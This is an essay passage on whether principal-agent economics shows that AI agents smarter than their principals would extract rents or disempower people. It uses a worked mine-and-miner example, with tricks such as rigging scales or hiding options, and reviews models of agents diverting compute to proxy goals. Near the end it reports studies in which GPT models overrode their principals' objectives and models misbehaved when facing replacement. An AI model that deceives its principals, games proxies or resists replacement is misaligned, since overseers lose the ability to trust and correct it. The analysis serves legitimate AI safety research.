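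Retirees also depend on whoever makes the law. Hanson noted in the 2009 post that citizens of a democracy might worry about large numbers of immigrants voting to overturn the law under which they prosper. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could weaken voting and consumer choice as means of control. Economies and states also have to serve people to some extent because they can't function without them, and the paper argues that AI could remove this less visible protection too. If so, people who lose control of the future may also find it hard to keep their retirement income.

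If the law does hold, people may still disagree about how bad losing control would be. A commenter under Hanson's 2019 post suggested that Hanson mainly wants to avoid war and the collapse of property rights, and regards a comfortable retirement as almost as good as keeping control. Another said the value of that retirement depends on what AI systems would do with the rest of the universe, and that many people would mind losing control less if those systems created other beings with good lives. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* thought peaceful disempowerment need not be bad, unless one feels a special loyalty to the human species.

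In his 2020 statement, Christiano takes the other side, counting a smaller fraction of influence as a loss even for people who are growing richer. Carlier and Davidson were not sure why the fraction mattered in itself. Their best guess was that resources are finite, so if AI systems decide how to use a galaxy, people can no longer use it for something else.

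## Whether agents smarter than their principals serve them worse

Christiano's argument about control needs only ordinary rents, but rents that grew with the intelligence of AI systems would hasten the loss of control. Hanson had written that researchers have not found smarter agents harder to manage. Christiano disputed this in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He said that most researchers in the area would expect a more intelligent agent to cause the same problems as a better-informed one. He added that many models of missing information concern things the principal could, in theory, deduce.

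Suppose the miner leaves behind rubble from which a good geologist could tell whether he made an effort. An owner who can read the rubble pays him 40 for working and keeps 1,460. The rubble is no use to an owner who can't read it, so she offers the bonus of 120 and keeps 1,420. Her lack of skill costs her 40, the same amount she lost before, when effort was hidden.

Christiano also pointed out that the models with perfectly rational agents have perfectly rational principals too, so neither is smarter than the other. He expected that adapting these models to people with limited reasoning would yield agency costs similar to those caused by missing information.

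Hanson replied that only some kinds of information cause agency failures, such as information about the agent's ability and effort. He saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of this information, and said that in human experience smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents. He said that economists had some models of less rational principals with perfectly rational agents, and that these "don't display huge added agency rents". He said that anyone who believed that an intelligence gap creates large agency problems should offer a concrete model.

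Christiano's comparison doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe. The owner who can't read the rubble loses no more than she would if she knew nothing about the miner's effort, and a miner ten times as clever would still gain only 40. But Hanson's doubt about the kind of information looks weak for AI. Rauba and colleagues note that a language model usually explains a decision after making it, and that its principal rarely sees the reasoning behind it. They expect inspection to get harder if models come to reason in internal numbers instead of words. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, likewise predicts that AI agents will have information their human principals lack.

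A reader found no such models in the five reviews that Hanson's post cites, and later asked him which ones he meant. Hanson sent a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". When the reader asked again, Hanson sent a narrower search and three papers. According to the reader, all three modeled either a perfectly rational principal or a principal and agent with the same limits. Hanson's replies therefore did not support his claim about existing models.

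Rohin Shah thought AI was most naturally modeled with a principal less rational than the agent. He argued that the standard models can't represent the outcome people fear, because a rational principal always does at least as well as she would by handing over nothing. The mine's owner, for instance, can always offer no bonus and keep 1,000. Because these models rule out worse outcomes by assumption, the modest losses they predict are no evidence that delegating to AI couldn't ruin people.

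### Carlier and Davidson's search

In their February 2020 review, Carlier and Davidson reported only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, after what they called extensive searching, including conversations with several contract theorists. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that most questions economists ask about limited rationality require the agent to be the one whose rationality is limited. A typical example is a firm that profits from the mistakes of the people it contracts with. Economists could limit the principal's rationality instead, but they have seldom had a reason to.

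Carlier and Davidson also found that results depend heavily on the details of each model. They quote a textbook passage saying that economists can prove very little in general about what the best contract looks like. They therefore expected no general answer to how large AI rents will be. Rents tend to be higher when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, so they could rise as AI systems take on harder work. But copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker, which could increase competition between agents and lower rents.

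Hanson objected that people constantly complain that economic theory is sensitive to its assumptions, and could say the same of any theory in any field. The reply was that new models might well show how much AI agents could extract, but that the existing ones describe different situations. This criticism is narrower than the one Hanson was answering, because someone can trust the model of the mine and still doubt that it applies to an owner who can't follow what the miner is doing.

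A LessWrong moderator who promoted the review praised the research but regretted that it did not describe how Carlier and Davidson searched the literature. The review's main finding is that something is missing from that literature, and readers who could not repeat the search had to trust that the two had looked in the right places. The reader who questioned Hanson also looked and found nothing, which gives the finding some independent support.

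### A miner who can rig the scales

Perfect rationality in these models only means choosing the best of a known set of options. The miner chooses between working and loafing, and the owner knows about both. A more intelligent agent might think of a third option. Carlier and Davidson expected AI systems to find more and more actions that their principals had not anticipated, some of them perhaps catastrophic. Economists call a principal's failure to conceive of such an action "unawareness."

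Suppose the miner can spend 10 to rig the scales so that any find looks good until he has been paid, and the owner has never thought of this. She offers the bonus of 120, expecting him to work and leave her with 1,420. Instead he loafs, rigs the scales and collects the bonus every time, gaining 110 instead of 40. Without his effort the mine yields only 1,000 on average, so she keeps 880. She would have done better to offer no bonus, and any damage from the rigging adds to her loss.

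An owner who knew about the trick would keep at least 1,000, because she could refuse to pay a bonus. She would also spend up to 420 on scales that the miner couldn't rig, since accurate scales would restore her 1,420. Unawareness differs from ordinary missing information in that an owner can write a contract that allows for effort she knows she can't see, but not for a trick she has never imagined.

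Even so, the fraud costs her no more than the bonus, and she will probably discover it when she sells the gold. A catastrophe requires an overlooked action that does enormous harm before anyone can stop it. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine develops a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

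They put a similar case to the microeconomist Daniel Garrett, who said it was easy to write a model in which the principal rewards an outcome without realising that a harmful action can produce it. He thought economists might have paid the case so little attention because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumption. He warned against reading the literature as proof that such incentives can't arise.

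Carlier and Davidson doubted that more models of this kind would help. People disagree about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a model has to assume the answer. Carlier and Davidson mentioned the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks simple terms in a system's objective can easily prevent harmful behaviour. He could not use an agency model to check whether his terms covered every harmful action. Economists also model principals who restrict what an agent may do instead of paying for results, but those models assume that the restrictions hold.

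Hanson disagreed in replies collected on the Alignment Forum under *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*. He pointed out that the model of supply and demand is useful even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions. He also argued that ordinary delegation involves plenty of unawareness, so if existing models missed a large share of real agency problems by leaving it out, economists would have a strong incentive to correct them. In his view, anyone who considers such models worthless must think that unawareness about AI will be of a very different type or scale. One of the two reviewers accepted that this was his view of the older scenario of a sudden takeover, the main subject of their discussion of unawareness. He thought the break with past experience counted against that scenario, but that it followed fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

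Christiano's scenario includes more familiar examples, such as police who hide their failures from the public that judges them by reported crime. The public's unawareness in such cases can begin with small deceptions and does not need a sudden leap.

### Models since the review

More recent work has begun to provide the models Hanson asked for, with mixed results. The best evidence for his view is a simulation in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2021). In each round an agent works, luck raises or lowers the output, and the principal pays the agent a share of it. Neither knows the average effect of luck, so they estimate it from the rounds they remember, which may be the last one, three or five, or all of them so far. The simulation covers 48 combinations of memory and luck, each run 700 times for 20 rounds.

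The principal did almost as well as in the standard model for every combination of their memories, even when the agent's was much better than hers. The agent lost between about 20% and 60% of what he would have earned in the standard model, and improving his own memory made no significant difference. A principal with a poor memory offered him a smaller share, so he bore most of the loss from her limitations. But memory is only a small part of intelligence, and the agent in this model can use his only to decide how hard to work. He has no way to fake output or discover a new action.

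In Deng and Li's *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026), the principal learns what an agent can do by watching it over time, and doesn't suspect that the agent is controlling what she sees. They give the example of a software developer who hides a faster way of working while the client is still deciding what to pay. If the principal can't check the agent's costs, the agent can take the entire surplus, which is the value of the work minus its true cost.

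The miner can use the same trick. If he loafs whenever the bonus is below 750, the owner will conclude that effort costs him 250, when it really costs him 40. A bonus of 750 costs her 500 on average, which is what effort adds to the yield, so she is just willing to pay it. The miner then works and gains 460.

| What happens | Bonus | Owner expects to keep | Owner keeps | Miner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
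| No bonus, no effort | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Miner works honestly | 120 | 1,420 | 1,420 | 40 |
| Miner exaggerates the cost of effort | 750 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 460 |
| Miner loafs and rigs the scales | 120 | 1,420 | 880, less any damage | 110 |

The result is close to what Hanson asked for, since a naive principal faces an agent who plans ahead and takes everything she could have gained as rent. Yet she ends up no worse off than if she had delegated nothing. Deng and Li assume that she can check results over time, so the agent has to deliver what she expects. The miner with the rigged scales doesn't have to deliver what the owner expects, and only he leaves the owner worse off than if no bonus had been offered.

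Checking the agent's costs as well as its results gives the principal only limited help. Deng and Li prove that even if every cost the agent claims has to be real, the agent can still secure at least 1/*e* of the possible surplus, or about 37%. The principal's share can be arbitrarily small, although they prove a minimum for her when the agent's options do not differ too much in value. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, reports a related conclusion from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, that in an economy where machines do most of the work, people's control would depend on how much of their effort they put into monitoring and checking that work.

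An agent might also correct the principal's ignorance voluntarily. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) examines a principal who hasn't thought of every type of agent she might be dealing with. If she has overlooked only the more expensive types, those types all have a reason to tell her, because otherwise she will offer them nothing worth accepting. But nobody tells her if she has overlooked only the more efficient types. This is bad for principals whose agents are more capable than they imagine, since those agents gain by keeping quiet.

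By contrast, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives some support to Hanson's intuition that a child ruler may do well to choose the more capable adviser. Delegating a task can be rational even if the agent's aims differ somewhat from the principal's, because a capable agent can reach opportunities she would never have had alone. But the agent's greater reach can also expose her to worse problems, so she has to compare the problems each of them would face as well as the two decision-makers.

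All these models involve a single principal. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a whole economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents care about their firm's profit but also about a proxy, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem, and may divert capacity to it. Market prices limit this diversion. When agents divert capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. The remaining useful computing then becomes more profitable, so agents that care about profit have less reason to divert more.

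Diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. In Pinter's model this loss reduces profits but not the agents' proxy scores, so the risk makes diversion relatively more attractive. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central estimates produced only the low level.

The owners in Pinter's model know exactly what their agents want and foresee how they will act, so the model doesn't test the effect of an intelligence gap. It does show a limit to Shah's point about rational principals. Each owner chooses sensibly given what the others do but ignores the risk her agents add for everyone, so a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can leave people better off.

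Hanson listed easy coordination among agents as something that makes delegation harder. In Pinter's model, putting the AI agents of more firms under a single controller can increase or reduce diversion, depending on which of two effects is stronger. The controller takes into account that diverting capacity lowers the wages its firms pay, which encourages diversion, but also that diversion exposes all of them to the common loss, which discourages it.

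### What AI systems have done

*Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) was an early attempt to study the question on real systems, using a simple shopping task. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives. When the researchers changed who knew what, the older GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier alignment. Two models and one task can't establish a trend, and both models are now far behind the best.

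Rauba and colleagues point to later simulations in which models learned that they were about to be replaced, which put their goals in conflict with their principals' goals. Leading models then misbehaved fairly consistently. This is evidence that capable agents can be unfaithful, but it doesn't show whether less capable agents are more faithful.

Comparing how often different models cheat would not settle the question either. If one company's most capable model cheated far less often than another company's weaker model, the first company might just have done more in training to prevent cheating. Even two models from the same company can differ in training as well as ability. Task difficulty matters too, because a weaker model may cheat on a problem that a stronger one can solve honestly, and the stronger model might behave worse on problems at the edge of its own ability. Testers can also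 count only the cheating they recognise, and a cleverer agent may be better at hiding it.

A fairer test of Hanson's claim would compare models of different ability that had the same kind of training, on tasks equally hard for each of them. The same people or systems would have to check all the work, so that the gap between agent and principal widened as the models became more able.
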